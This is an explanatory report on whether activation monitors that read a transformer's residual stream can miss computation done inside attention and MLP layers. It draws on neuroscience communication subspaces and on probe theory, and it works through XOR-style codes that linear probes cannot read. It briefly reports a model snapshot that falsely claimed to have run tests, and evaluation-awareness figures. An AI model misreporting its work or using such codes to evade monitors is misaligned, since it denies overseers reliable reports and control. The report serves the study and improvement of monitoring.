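# Computation Inside Transformer Layers That Residual-Stream Monitors May Miss

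## How transformer layers share a residual stream, and what monitors read from it

An activation monitor is a classifier or other tool that flags behaviour of concern, such as help with a cyberattack, by reading a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. By late 2026 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were running such monitors on their public models. Most monitors whose workings are public read only the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer computes in its own internal spaces and adds only the result to the stream. A model might therefore compute something relevant to safety inside a layer without leaving a readable trace in the stream.

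### The stream and the block update

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each token a starting vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block holds two layers. The attention layer moves information between token positions, and the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the block as two additions. With x for the stream as it enters the block:

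x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The vector x″ then enters the next block, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. The vector that one layer adds is its module update, which a researcher can study separately from the stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) relies on this distinction. A probe on the update tests what information one layer's output carries, while comparing the stream just before and after the update tests how that layer changed the information available.

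Researchers say a layer reads from the stream when it multiplies the stream vector by a learned matrix, and writes to the stream when it adds its update. Layers have no delete operation, so a layer can remove an earlier write only by adding a vector that cancels it.

The two equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat it as roughly a change of scale, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. A short technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, takes a stricter view. The stream is a sum of updates, but each update depends nonlinearly on the stream before it. Adding a vector v at block 10 does not simply shift the stream at block 20 by v, because every layer in between receives a different input and returns a different update. Even a network with no residual stream fits the same summation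 formula, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others. The additive design therefore does not guarantee that a linear tool will read the stream correctly, so such tools have to be judged by their results.

### Inside an MLP layer

In its classic form the layer computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The up-projection W₁ turns the d numbers of the stream vector into m numbers, with m much larger than d. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each of the m numbers separately; the original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The results are the MLP hidden activations. The down-projection W₂ turns them into a vector of d numbers, which is the module update. Because m is larger than d, many different sets of hidden activations yield exactly the same update.

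Many newer models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated version called SwiGLU. It has two up-projections, G and U, and multiplies their results entry by entry (the ∘ below):

MLP(x) = W₂ [ s(Gx) ∘ Ux ]

Here s(z) is z times the logistic sigmoid of z, so it is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive. Each hidden activation is now a product of two readings of the stream. Suppose one reading is high when the text concerns a password and the other is high when the person asking does not own the account. The product is large only when both conditions hold, so the hidden unit computes their conjunction. Whether a monitor can find that conjunction in the stream depends on W₂ and on what else the layers write at that position.

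### Inside an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices turn the stream vector at every position into a query q, a key k and a value v. For position i, the head compares the query with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √n)

where n is the length of the query vector. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The table of these weights is the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix O carries the average back to the width of the stream:

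updateᵢ = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The update of the whole layer is the sum over its heads.

An attention head never writes its attention pattern to the residual stream. If a position attends to one earlier position with weight 0.7 and another with weight 0.3, its stream receives the weighted sum of their values but not the weights. If the two values are identical, any other split between them would give the same sum. The score qᵢ · kⱼ also combines information from two positions, so a head can test a relation between tokens, such as whether two names match, and write only a consequence of the answer.

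### Probes, sparse autoencoders and lenses

A linear probe scores an activation vector x with a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, w · x + b. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples and fit w so that the scores separate one class from the other. If a single direction w does this across contexts, the property is linearly readable. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For example, Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger set off a hidden harmful goal. Probes on the residual stream predicted when these models would defect, with an AUC above 0.99. The probes' training examples paired a generic question about doing something dangerous with the answers yes and no, and contained nothing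 about the trigger.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that needs no labels, to reconstruct activation vectors as x ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are a large dictionary of directions, called features, and only a few entries of z are nonzero. The training objective penalises the reconstruction error plus the total size of z. Researchers then interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. They can train an SAE on a layer's output or on the residual stream, but either way it leaves some of the activation unexplained.

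Vocabulary lenses translate an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the stream vector from a middle block and applies the step that normally turns the last stream vector into a prediction. It normalises the vector, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. The highest-scoring tokens roughly indicate what the vector represents. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a way to measure what the logit lens misses, which is to train a small nonlinear network to correct the vector before applying the lens, then count how much more often the right token scores highest. A large gain means that the information is in the stream, but in a form that is not aligned with the model's output.

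### Why the residual stream became the usual place to read

An early layer can influence a later one only by changing the residual stream at some position, so a monitor in the middle of the model receives, in one vector per token, the combined output of every layer below it. The model already computes these vectors, so monitoring them takes little extra compute. In tests published in 2025, Anthropic reduced the compute needed for monitoring by more than a factor of ten by using a probe as the first stage of a monitoring system.

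Another reason to study the residual stream is that other components proved hard to interpret. Early work tried to explain networks neuron by neuron, but single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things at once, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Attention heads do too, and attention patterns are often misleading as explanations. Probing studies, meanwhile, have recovered parts of speech, facts and world knowledge from the stream. *What do your logits know?* (2026) compares how much information vision-language models retain at successive levels, and adds support for the view that the stream holds much of the information in a query. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that recent safety studies have increasingly made the stream their main object of analysis.

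Reading from the residual stream has one technical drawback. The stream has no special axes, so a feature may lie along any direction, and a researcher first has to find that direction with labels or a dictionary. In the hidden layer of an MLP, by contrast, a single axis can mean something by itself, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately.

### Monitors in use

Google DeepMind has published the most detail about a monitor on a live product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes take residual-stream activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. The baseline probe is linear and averages w · x over all tokens. The nonlinear design they selected passes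 each token's activation vector through a small MLP, combines the results with attention weights inside windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest window score. When the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range, about 8% of cases, a full language model classifies the input instead. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars.

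Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the model's intermediate activations at each token, averages the scores over a sliding window, and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same two-stage design. For Fable 5.1, the version on general release, a probe on internal activations screens all traffic for cyber misuse, and a separate language model then examines the exchanges it flags.

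OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they run on two models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it. In a September post on the release of its Astra model, OpenAI said one purpose of the classifiers is to detect cyber abuse.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that is more elaborate than Anthropic's linear probe. It has about 350,000 parameters and reads the residual stream as it enters a chosen set of blocks. Each vector passes through a learned projection and a nonlinearity, and a small recurrent network then carries a running summary from token to token. With the alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of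 harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model that read only the text. A linear probe is the special case of their framework with no nonlinearity and no memory.

Developers also read the stream when they audit a model before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. They trained the pair to reconstruct residual-stream activations. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied this tool to a coding session in which an early snapshot of the model reported test runs that never happened. At the tokens where the model reported those runs, the descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Published safety assessments now use such readings. For the successor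 model, Mythos 5.2, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that in 43% of audit transcripts the internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made.

### The blind-spot argument

The worry about computation inside the layers rests on four premises.

1. Monitors read the residual stream, and mostly read it linearly.
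2. Attention and MLP layers compute in internal spaces that they write out only in part.
3. Some of what they compute there is relevant to safety and affects behaviour.
4. The trace of that computation in the residual stream is missing or not linearly readable.

If all four hold, monitors systematically miss this kind of computation. Better labels or a lower alarm threshold would not help, because the vector the monitor receives either lacks the information or holds it in a form the monitor cannot use.

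*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) already acknowledges a narrower version of the claim that residual-stream monitors may miss computation. It applies a vocabulary lens to models that do hidden steps of a calculation while outputting filler tokens such as dots. The lens recovers some of those steps on tasks whose intermediate results are single nameable things, such as a number or a city. It cannot detect computation in attention patterns or in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores, and a different lens would not remove this limit.

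The first premise is right that monitors read the residual stream, but only half right that they read it linearly. Google DeepMind and Reflection AI both report using the residual stream as input, but both chose nonlinear probes, which can detect combinations of directions that no single weighted sum would separate. For the fourth premise to hold against such monitors, the trace must be absent or too tangled for a small network to recover. The second premise follows almost directly from the algebra, because W₂ maps many hidden states to the same update and an attention head writes a weighted average without the weights.

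The third and fourth premises are harder to reconcile. A layer can affect the model's output only through the stream, so a computation that affects behaviour must change the stream somewhere. The argument therefore depends on cases in which the effect of a computation reaches the stream but its content does not. For instance, a layer might test for a trigger phrase and add only a vector that makes one word more likely. A monitor could then detect that the word had become more likely but find no sign of the test.

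## Communication subspaces and private activity in the brain

Neuroscientists have found activity inside one brain area that has no detectable relation to activity in the next. They describe an area's activity as a vector with one entry per neuron, much as AI researchers describe a model's activations, and test which directions in that space predict activity in another area. João Semedo and his colleagues did this for two visual areas and found that only a few directions in one predicted activity in the other. In a 2019 paper in *Neuron*, they called this small set of directions a communication subspace. Semedo's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain*, reports the same study and its controls. Kaufman and colleagues had argued in 2014 that while a monkey prepares an arm movement, its cortical activity changes along directions that do not drive the muscles.

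### The recordings

V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and it projects densely to V2. Semedo analysed recordings that Adam Kohn's group had made simultaneously in both areas of three anaesthetised macaques. A grid of 96 electrodes recorded from V1, and movable electrodes recorded from the layers of V2 that receive input from V1. A screen showed the animals drifting stripes at eight orientations, 400 times each. Five recording sessions with eight orientations each gave 40 data sets.

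A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same stripes appear. Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond bins, subtracted its average response to those stripes, and analysed the remaining fluctuations. Two areas that respond to the same picture will correlate even if neither influences the other, so Semedo removed the average response to test whether an unusual pattern in V1 goes along with an unusual pattern in V2.

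He also needed a baseline, since the method or the sample of neurons alone might produce a low number of dimensions. He set aside some of the V1 neurons as a second target, matched to the V2 sample in number (15 to 31 neurons) and firing rates. He then used the activity of the remaining V1 neurons, the source population, to predict the activity of both targets.

The source population predicted both targets about equally well, explaining 15.2% of the variance in V2 and 12.9% in the other V1 neurons. A single source neuron explained only around 1% of a target neuron's variance. These percentages are low partly because the electrodes sampled few of the relevant cells. In a noiseless simulation where 1,000 source neurons fully determined the target, a sample of 100 explained only 19% of its variance.

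### Reduced-rank regression

The method behind the main result is a restricted form of linear regression. Let X be a table of source activity, with a row for each time bin and a column for each of p source neurons, and let Y be the same kind of table for q target neurons. The model is

Y ≈ XB

where B has p rows and q columns. Each column of B holds the weights that predict one target neuron. In ordinary regression the columns can all point in different directions, so almost any change in source activity may alter the prediction for some target neuron.

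Reduced-rank regression limits B to rank m, so every column of B is a combination of the same m weight vectors. The calculation has four steps.

1. Fit ordinary least squares: B₀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.
2. Compute the predictions XB₀ and find their m main patterns of variation (their principal components). Put these in the columns of a matrix V, which has q rows.
3. Keep only the part of the prediction that lies along those patterns: B = B₀VVᵀ.
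4. Repeat for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare the results on data that the fit did not use.

The m columns of B₀V are the predictive dimensions of the source. All the information the model uses passes through m numbers per time bin, however many neurons are in the source and target populations. Semedo used ten-fold cross-validation to choose m, taking the smallest value whose performance came within one standard error of the best.

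A small example shows how the communicated direction can differ from the largest one. Take three source neurons with fluctuations

x₁ = g + d

x₂ = g − d

x₃ = e

where g, d and e vary independently with variances 9, 1 and 1. Neurons 1 and 2 mostly rise and fall together, because they share g, and differ only slightly, because of d. Two target neurons respond to the difference alone:

y₁ = x₁ − x₂

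y₂ = 2(x₁ − x₂)

The columns of B are (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0). The second is twice the first, so B has rank one, and (1, −1, 0) is the only predictive dimension. If the source neurons deviate from their averages by (5, 3, 1), the targets deviate by (2, 4). If the source neurons instead deviate by (10, 8, −4), the targets still deviate by (2, 4), because the source activity has changed only along the private dimensions, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

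The joint fluctuation of neurons 1 and 2 makes up 86% of the variance in the source, and the communicated difference makes up about 10%. A researcher who summarised the source by its single largest dimension would keep most of its activity but predict nothing about the target. In real recordings, noise in the target neurons would keep the two fitted columns from being exactly proportional, so ordinary regression would return a matrix of rank two. But the second dimension would not improve predictions on new data, so cross-validation would select m = 1.

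*Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (Wu, 2025) extends the technique to noise that differs between directions and introduces a measure of how closely the communication axes align with the main modes of neural activity. In the example, that alignment is zero.

### Few dimensions, and not the dominant ones

The averages from Semedo's 40 data sets show how differently the same V1 source related to its two targets.

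| Measure | Predicting V2 | Predicting other V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive dimensions needed | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Dimensions of the target's own shared activity | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Performance left after removing the V1–V2 predictive dimensions from the source | 0% | 31% |
| Performance left after removing as many V1–V1 predictive dimensions | 24% | 6% |

V2's activity was more complex than that of the target neurons in V1, so low complexity doesn't explain why fewer dimensions were enough to predict V2. Less complex activity can be predicted from fewer dimensions, and if all V2 neurons fired identically, one would be enough. Semedo measured complexity with factor analysis, which separates the fluctuations that neurons share from each neuron's own noise. The number of predictive dimensions roughly matched the target's complexity within V1 but was less than half of it for V2.

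V1's private activity includes fluctuations shared among its neurons, not just noise in single neurons. After Semedo removed all activity in the source V1 neurons that predicted V2, the remaining activity still predicted other V1 neurons with 31% of the original performance. These shared fluctuations have no linear counterpart in the recorded V2 neurons.

He then ranked the source dimensions by the size of their shared fluctuations and used only the largest, which he called dominant, as predictors. They predicted the activity of other V1 neurons almost as well as the best possible dimensions did. They were clearly worse at predicting V2 activity, and it almost always took more dominant dimensions than predictive ones to reach the same accuracy.

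Semedo's simulation suggests that the communication subspace does not arise simply because only a fraction of V1 neurons send fibres to V2. With 10,000 source neurons, the regression found 15.6 predictive dimensions when just 5% of them projected to the target, and 15.2 when all of them did. The number fell to 4.6 only when he built all the connection weights from five basic patterns. Byron Yu, one of Semedo's supervisors, says in the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use "Subspace" Communication to Talk to One Another* that the idea is "all about how the weights of the connections are configured".

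This arrangement could let a brain route signals selectively. If two downstream areas draw on different subspaces of the same source, a change in the source's activity that does not affect one area can still drive the other. The source could also strengthen or weaken its influence by producing more or less activity inside a subspace, without any change to synapses. Semedo demonstrated selective routing in a simulation, but the recordings do not show that the animals use it.

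A dimension that is private for one orientation of the stripes might be predictive for another. When Semedo fitted one model to all eight orientations, the number of V2 predictive dimensions rose to 5.2, still well below the 9.6 dimensions of V2's own activity. Removing all of them left 18% of the original performance in predicting other V1 neurons. The subspace he found from fluctuations alone also kept 85% of the achievable performance in predicting complete responses, including the stimulus component, while a random subspace of the same size kept 16%.

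Other recordings gave more mixed results. In one anaesthetised monkey shown a natural movie, V1 activity again predicted V2 activity through fewer dimensions than V2's complexity would allow. In two awake monkeys performing a visual task, V1 predicted the higher area V4 through 0.66 dimensions on average, compared with 1.04 for other V1 neurons. The difference is in the same direction, but an average below one implies that the method sometimes found no predictive dimension. When the V1 and V2 neurons responded to different parts of the visual field, a single dimension was usually enough, and it coincided with V1's dominant activity. The mismatch between dominant and predictive activity therefore occurs in some pairs of populations but not all.

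The number of dimensions found depends on the amount of data. With 100 presentations per orientation instead of 400, the method found an average of one dimension for each target, and the difference between the targets disappeared. The estimates of 2.2 and 3.5 show that one link has fewer dimensions than the other, but they do not establish the true number for either.

### Preparing a movement without making it

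The work on motor cortex began from a puzzle described in *Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017). Kaufman and colleagues recorded from the primary motor cortex and the dorsal premotor cortex of monkeys that reached for targets along straight or curved paths. On each trial the monkey saw the target but had to wait for a signal before moving. During the wait, neurons in both areas changed their firing according to the coming movement, but the muscles stayed quiet even though both areas project to the spinal cord.

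Kaufman and colleagues proposed that preparatory activity doesn't move the muscles because its effects cancel out. The standard explanation had been that it is a weaker version of movement activity, too weak to cross a threshold. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one neuron speeds up by five spikes per second and the other slows down by five, the sum stays the same and the muscle's response doesn't change. Directions of activity that cancel like this form the output-null space of the connection from cortex to muscle, and directions that do move the muscle are called output-potent. Kaufman and colleagues found that preparatory activity avoided the output-potent directions, the ones that relate cortex to muscles during movement.

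Output-null and private dimensions are closely related but defined differently. An output-null dimension depends on a particular output map, here the one from cortex to muscle, whereas a private dimension is defined by the statistical relationship between two sets of recordings. The studies also used different data. Kaufman and colleagues analysed responses averaged over many trials, while Semedo and colleagues analysed fluctuations from moment to moment.

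Lebedev called the hypothesis novel and potentially paradigm-shifting, but objected that it appears to contradict some earlier results. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (Darlington and Lisberger, 2020) later added to the doubts with evidence from a frontal area that helps monkeys follow a moving object with their eyes. Preparatory changes in firing there predicted the movement that followed, which Darlington and Lisberger took as evidence against the null-space account. They proposed that the area's output sets the gain, meaning how strongly visual motion drives the eyes. A higher gain produces no movement until there is motion to follow. Even so, the pattern of activity was partly reorganised between preparation and movement.

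The null-space account still has support in motor cortex. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) cites several studies in which activity moved between orthogonal sets of dimensions when movement began, and extends the test to regions across the brain. Overall, the evidence makes output-null preparation plausible for reaching but does not establish it as a general rule for how brains hold back a movement.

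If the account is right, motor preparation also shows how activity can affect later output without affecting output at the time. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) models a circuit in which the preparatory state is the starting point for the movement. The state settles in the output-null space, and connections within the circuit later turn it into muscle commands. Early in preparation, activity strays slightly outside the null space and would make the hand drift unless something else blocked it. Adding a penalty for premature movement removes most of this problem, provided that the circuit can correct itself through feedback.

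### Correlation, transmission and missing variables

Reduced-rank regression measures how well one population's activity predicts another's, not what one sends to the other. In Semedo's own bottleneck simulation, an average of only 5 of the 100 observed source neurons projected to the target, but the regression found about three times that many predictive dimensions. A neuron that doesn't project to the target can still predict its activity if it fluctuates together with neurons that do. A third area that drives both populations would also make one predict the other. For this reason, *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) uses the term "additive interaction subspaces" instead of "communication subspace" for regressions on simultaneous activity.

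*Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity* (2022) compared activity in V1 and V2 at a range of time lags. The correlation peaked sharply when V1 led V2 by 2 to 3 milliseconds, which fits the known conduction delay, and the peak vanished when the two populations covered different parts of the visual field. Both findings suggest that the peak came from direct V1 input to V2. Interactions from V2 to V1 were less precisely timed, and may run through several synapses or reflect feedback to both areas from more distant ones.

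Intervention gives stronger evidence than timing. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. Each area influenced the other, but which neurons it affected changed within a tenth of a second. Feedback to V1 changed even faster when the picture shown predicted a reward. A subspace fitted to a whole recording may therefore blend several short-lived channels. A 2026 conference abstract, *Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability*, says it is still unclear whether direct projections, indirect pathways or brain-wide modulation carry the shared activity. Its approach is to label the neurons that project from one area to the other and compute predictive subspaces from those.

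Activity that appears private may also have reached the target and become unrecognisable there. Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, simulated two networks of spiking neurons, with one-way connections from a sender to a receiver. Either network could generate its own large patterns if its inhibitory connections were made wider or slower. When the sender produced patterns through wider inhibition, they spread to the receiver, and the average correlation between a sender neuron and a receiver neuron was 0.085. When the receiver produced the patterns, the average was 0.006, although the connections from the sender were unchanged. The receiver's own dynamics had made the relation between the two networks nonlinear or, in some settings, chaotic. A linear measure of communication could therefore be low even when the connection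 is intact.

*Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* (2025) derives the communication subspace from the correlations among all neurons in a circuit, so the subspace again depends on the dynamics of the whole circuit as well as on the weights between the two areas. The November 2026 version adds the testable prediction that the subspace has the fewest dimensions, and predicts best, in the frequency band where V1 and V2 fluctuate most coherently, and that this band moves to higher frequencies as the contrast of the picture increases. If so, the number of dimensions between two areas is not fixed.

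A modulating variable can hide a channel altogether. In the example with three source neurons, suppose that the first target follows

y₁ = z(x₁ − x₂)

where z is a signal from elsewhere that is +1 half of the time and −1 the other half, independently of the source. Over a long recording the positive and negative relations cancel, and linear regression gives (1, −1, 0) a weight of zero. The direction looks private, although together with z it determines the target completely. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* addresses this kind of problem by adding a modulator to reduced-rank regression, which could be running speed, pupil size or the activity of a third population.

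Semedo partly guarded against such cases by using distance covariance analysis, which detects any statistical dependence, linear or not. After subtracting the linear predictions, he still found a relation between V1 and V2, so the link has a nonlinear component. That component lay inside the subspace that the linear method had already identified. A large hidden nonlinear channel is therefore unlikely in these recordings, though the limited number of neurons and trials could have concealed a small one.

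The animals' state is a further concern. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* (2022) also found a large null space between V1 and V2 in anaesthetised primates viewing gratings, and lists the anaesthesia and the simplicity of the images as possible causes. Newer studies increasingly record from awake, active animals. In *Subspace communication in the hippocampal-retrosplenial axis*, Gonzalez, Vöröslakos and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,024 recording channels in behaving mice to follow activity from the hippocampus, which is central to memory and navigation, to one of its cortical targets.

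### A hypothesis about linked modules

This reasoning also applies to systems without neurons. Let x be the activity inside any module and let xB be what the next module receives. Activity along a direction that B maps to zero doesn't change xB, however large it is, while a small fluctuation along another direction can determine all of xB. The size of an internal pattern is therefore not a reliable guide to its effect downstream.

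The hypothesis for any system of linked modules is that a module's dominant activity need not be what it sends. The brain data support this as a possibility, but it does not always happen, since dominant activity predicted other neurons' activity well within V1 and between populations with different visual fields. The data are weaker evidence that private activity is useful, because Semedo's main recordings came from anaesthetised animals with no task, and the best candidate for a function, motor preparation, relies on recurrent connections that later carry the private state into the output. In an artificial network, B is a known matrix, so researchers can calculate its null space directly instead of inferring it from correlations, but whether an MLP layer uses that space has to be tested.

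## Absent from the residual stream, or present but not linearly readable

In the standard transformer design, the residual stream is the only path from one layer to the next, so anything a layer computes that later layers use must be in the stream in some form. A monitor that relies on a linear probe can still miss it, because linear probes can recover only some of those forms.

### The stream determines every later step

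Because the weights are fixed, the stream vectors entering a block, such as block 20, at all positions determine every query, key and value in that block. (Most current models also rotate the queries and keys, by an angle that depends only on the token's position.) The queries, keys and values determine the attention updates, and the stream with those updates added determines the MLP hidden activations and the MLP updates. Adding the MLP updates gives the vectors that enter block 21. The same reasoning applies to each later block, so the vectors entering block 20 also determine the probabilities for the next token.

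Each step takes only the stream vectors as input, so if two runs have the same stream vectors at block 20, they have the same keys, values, attention patterns, hidden activations and output from there on.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in working models in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If the residual stream determines them, the cache adds no information beyond the stream. Qasim and colleagues recomputed the keys and values from the stream in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In five of the models, the results matched the cache bit for bit in every layer.

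The sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, was a partial exception. Its values matched everywhere, and its keys matched in the 5 layers with ordinary attention. Its keys differed in the other 29 layers, which use a sliding window, so each position attends only to a recent stretch of text. These layers rotate a key according to its position in the window rather than in the whole text. The stream vector and the position in the window are still enough to determine the key.

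In a second experiment, they gave a small model the question "What language is spoken in France?" and, at one layer, replaced its entire residual stream with the stream from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra". Replacing the stream gave zero divergence from the output probabilities of the Australian run at each of the 30 layers of one model and the 24 layers of another. If the code was correct, this had to happen, because the same weights were processing the same vectors, so the experiment is best understood as a check that these models have no side channel.

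Qasim and colleagues did not test the guarantee on models above 4 billion parameters or on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. The derivation should apply to mixture-of-experts models as long as they choose the MLPs using only the stream vector. It does not directly apply to models where a late layer reuses keys and values from an earlier one, because information can then bypass the stream at the layers in between.

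The guarantee also requires the vectors at all positions. Suppose a password appears at position 5, and the last position first attends to it in block 25. At block 20, the vector at position 5 contains usable information about the password, but the vector at the last position may not. A monitor that reads only the last position could miss the password, while one that reads every position at least receives that information as input.

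### One vector can identify the whole prompt

The derivation runs forwards from the monitored layer, so it does not cover what a model computed earlier. A theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by showing that two different prompts almost surely produce different stream vectors at their last tokens.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the nonlinearities are smooth, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing in. It can't be zero for all weights, because for any two prompts one can construct weights that give them different vectors. Starting from random weights, gradient descent almost surely never moves them into that set. The theorem also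 assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, and rounding weights to a few bits could break it. In billions of comparisons across six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same vector.

A model computes all its activations from the prompt, so a vector that identifies the prompt determines all of them, including those in earlier layers and at other positions. In principle, a single vector at the last token is enough to determine them.

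Extracting the information is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm needs the vectors at every position of a layer. Working from left to right, it appends candidate tokens to the text recovered so far, runs the model, and keeps the token whose vector matches the one at that position. They leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since each set of vectors matches only one input text. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between vectors, so two could differ only in a remote decimal place, and no classifier trained on a few thousand examples would find that difference.

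### Two codes that a linear probe misses

Let a be +1 if a model affirms a claim and −1 if it denies it. Let b be +1 if the model knows the claim is true and −1 if it knows the claim is false. The product ab is −1 whenever the model contradicts its own knowledge. Apart from the choice of sign, the product is XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

Suppose the stream stores a and b, each +1 or −1, on separate axes, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe for ab computes w₁a + w₂b plus a constant, which does not affect the ranking. Negating both a and b leaves ab unchanged but negates w₁a + w₂b. Doing this to a positive case (ab = +1) and a negative case (ab = −1) therefore reverses their order. Every pair that the probe ranks correctly is matched by one that it ranks incorrectly, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. With weights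 3 and 1, for example, the positive cases score 4 and −4 and the negative cases score 2 and −2, so one positive case ranks above both negative cases and the other ranks below both.

Accuracy can make the probe look better than this. With the same weights and a threshold of 3, the probe flags only the case where a and b are both +1. It classifies three of the four cases correctly (75%), even though its AUC is 0.5.

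Two hidden units in an MLP layer solve the problem.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum minus 1 | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +1 |

A linear probe on these hidden activations can recover ab perfectly. Whether a linear probe on the residual stream can do so depends on the down-projection. If the projection writes both units along a new direction with the same sign, ab becomes linearly readable in the stream. If it writes them with opposite signs, the update contains only a + b, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the product stays inside the layer as output-null activity. The stream still contains a and b, so a nonlinear monitor can compute their product.

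A property can also be hidden on an axis that researchers think they understand. Suppose the coordinate x along one direction takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. Its sign shows whether a text is in English or French, and its absolute value shows whether the text contains a password. A linear probe on x for language has an AUC of 1. A linear probe for passwords would need to rank both 3 and −3 above 1 and −1, but it gets only half of these comparisons right in either direction, so its AUC is 0.5. Squaring x separates the two groups, giving 9 for texts with a password and 1 for the others. A researcher who had found the language probe might label the axis "language" and not check it for other properties.

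### Information relative to a reader

Ordinary information theory does not distinguish between these codes and a plain linear one, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with a chosen class V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f takes an observation X and assigns a probability to every value of the unknown Y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the class can achieve:

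H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

Let H_V(Y) be the same quantity for predictors that do not receive X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The class V must include predictors that ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

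In the XOR example, the answer ab is equally likely to take either value, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. Let V be the linear probes that convert their score into a probability. Any slope that raises the predicted probability in one positive case lowers it by a matching amount in the other, and the log loss rises more in the second case than it falls in the first. The best linear probe therefore predicts 50% every time and has 0 bits of usable information. A network with two hidden ReLU units can make its log loss arbitrarily small, so it has 1 bit of usable information.

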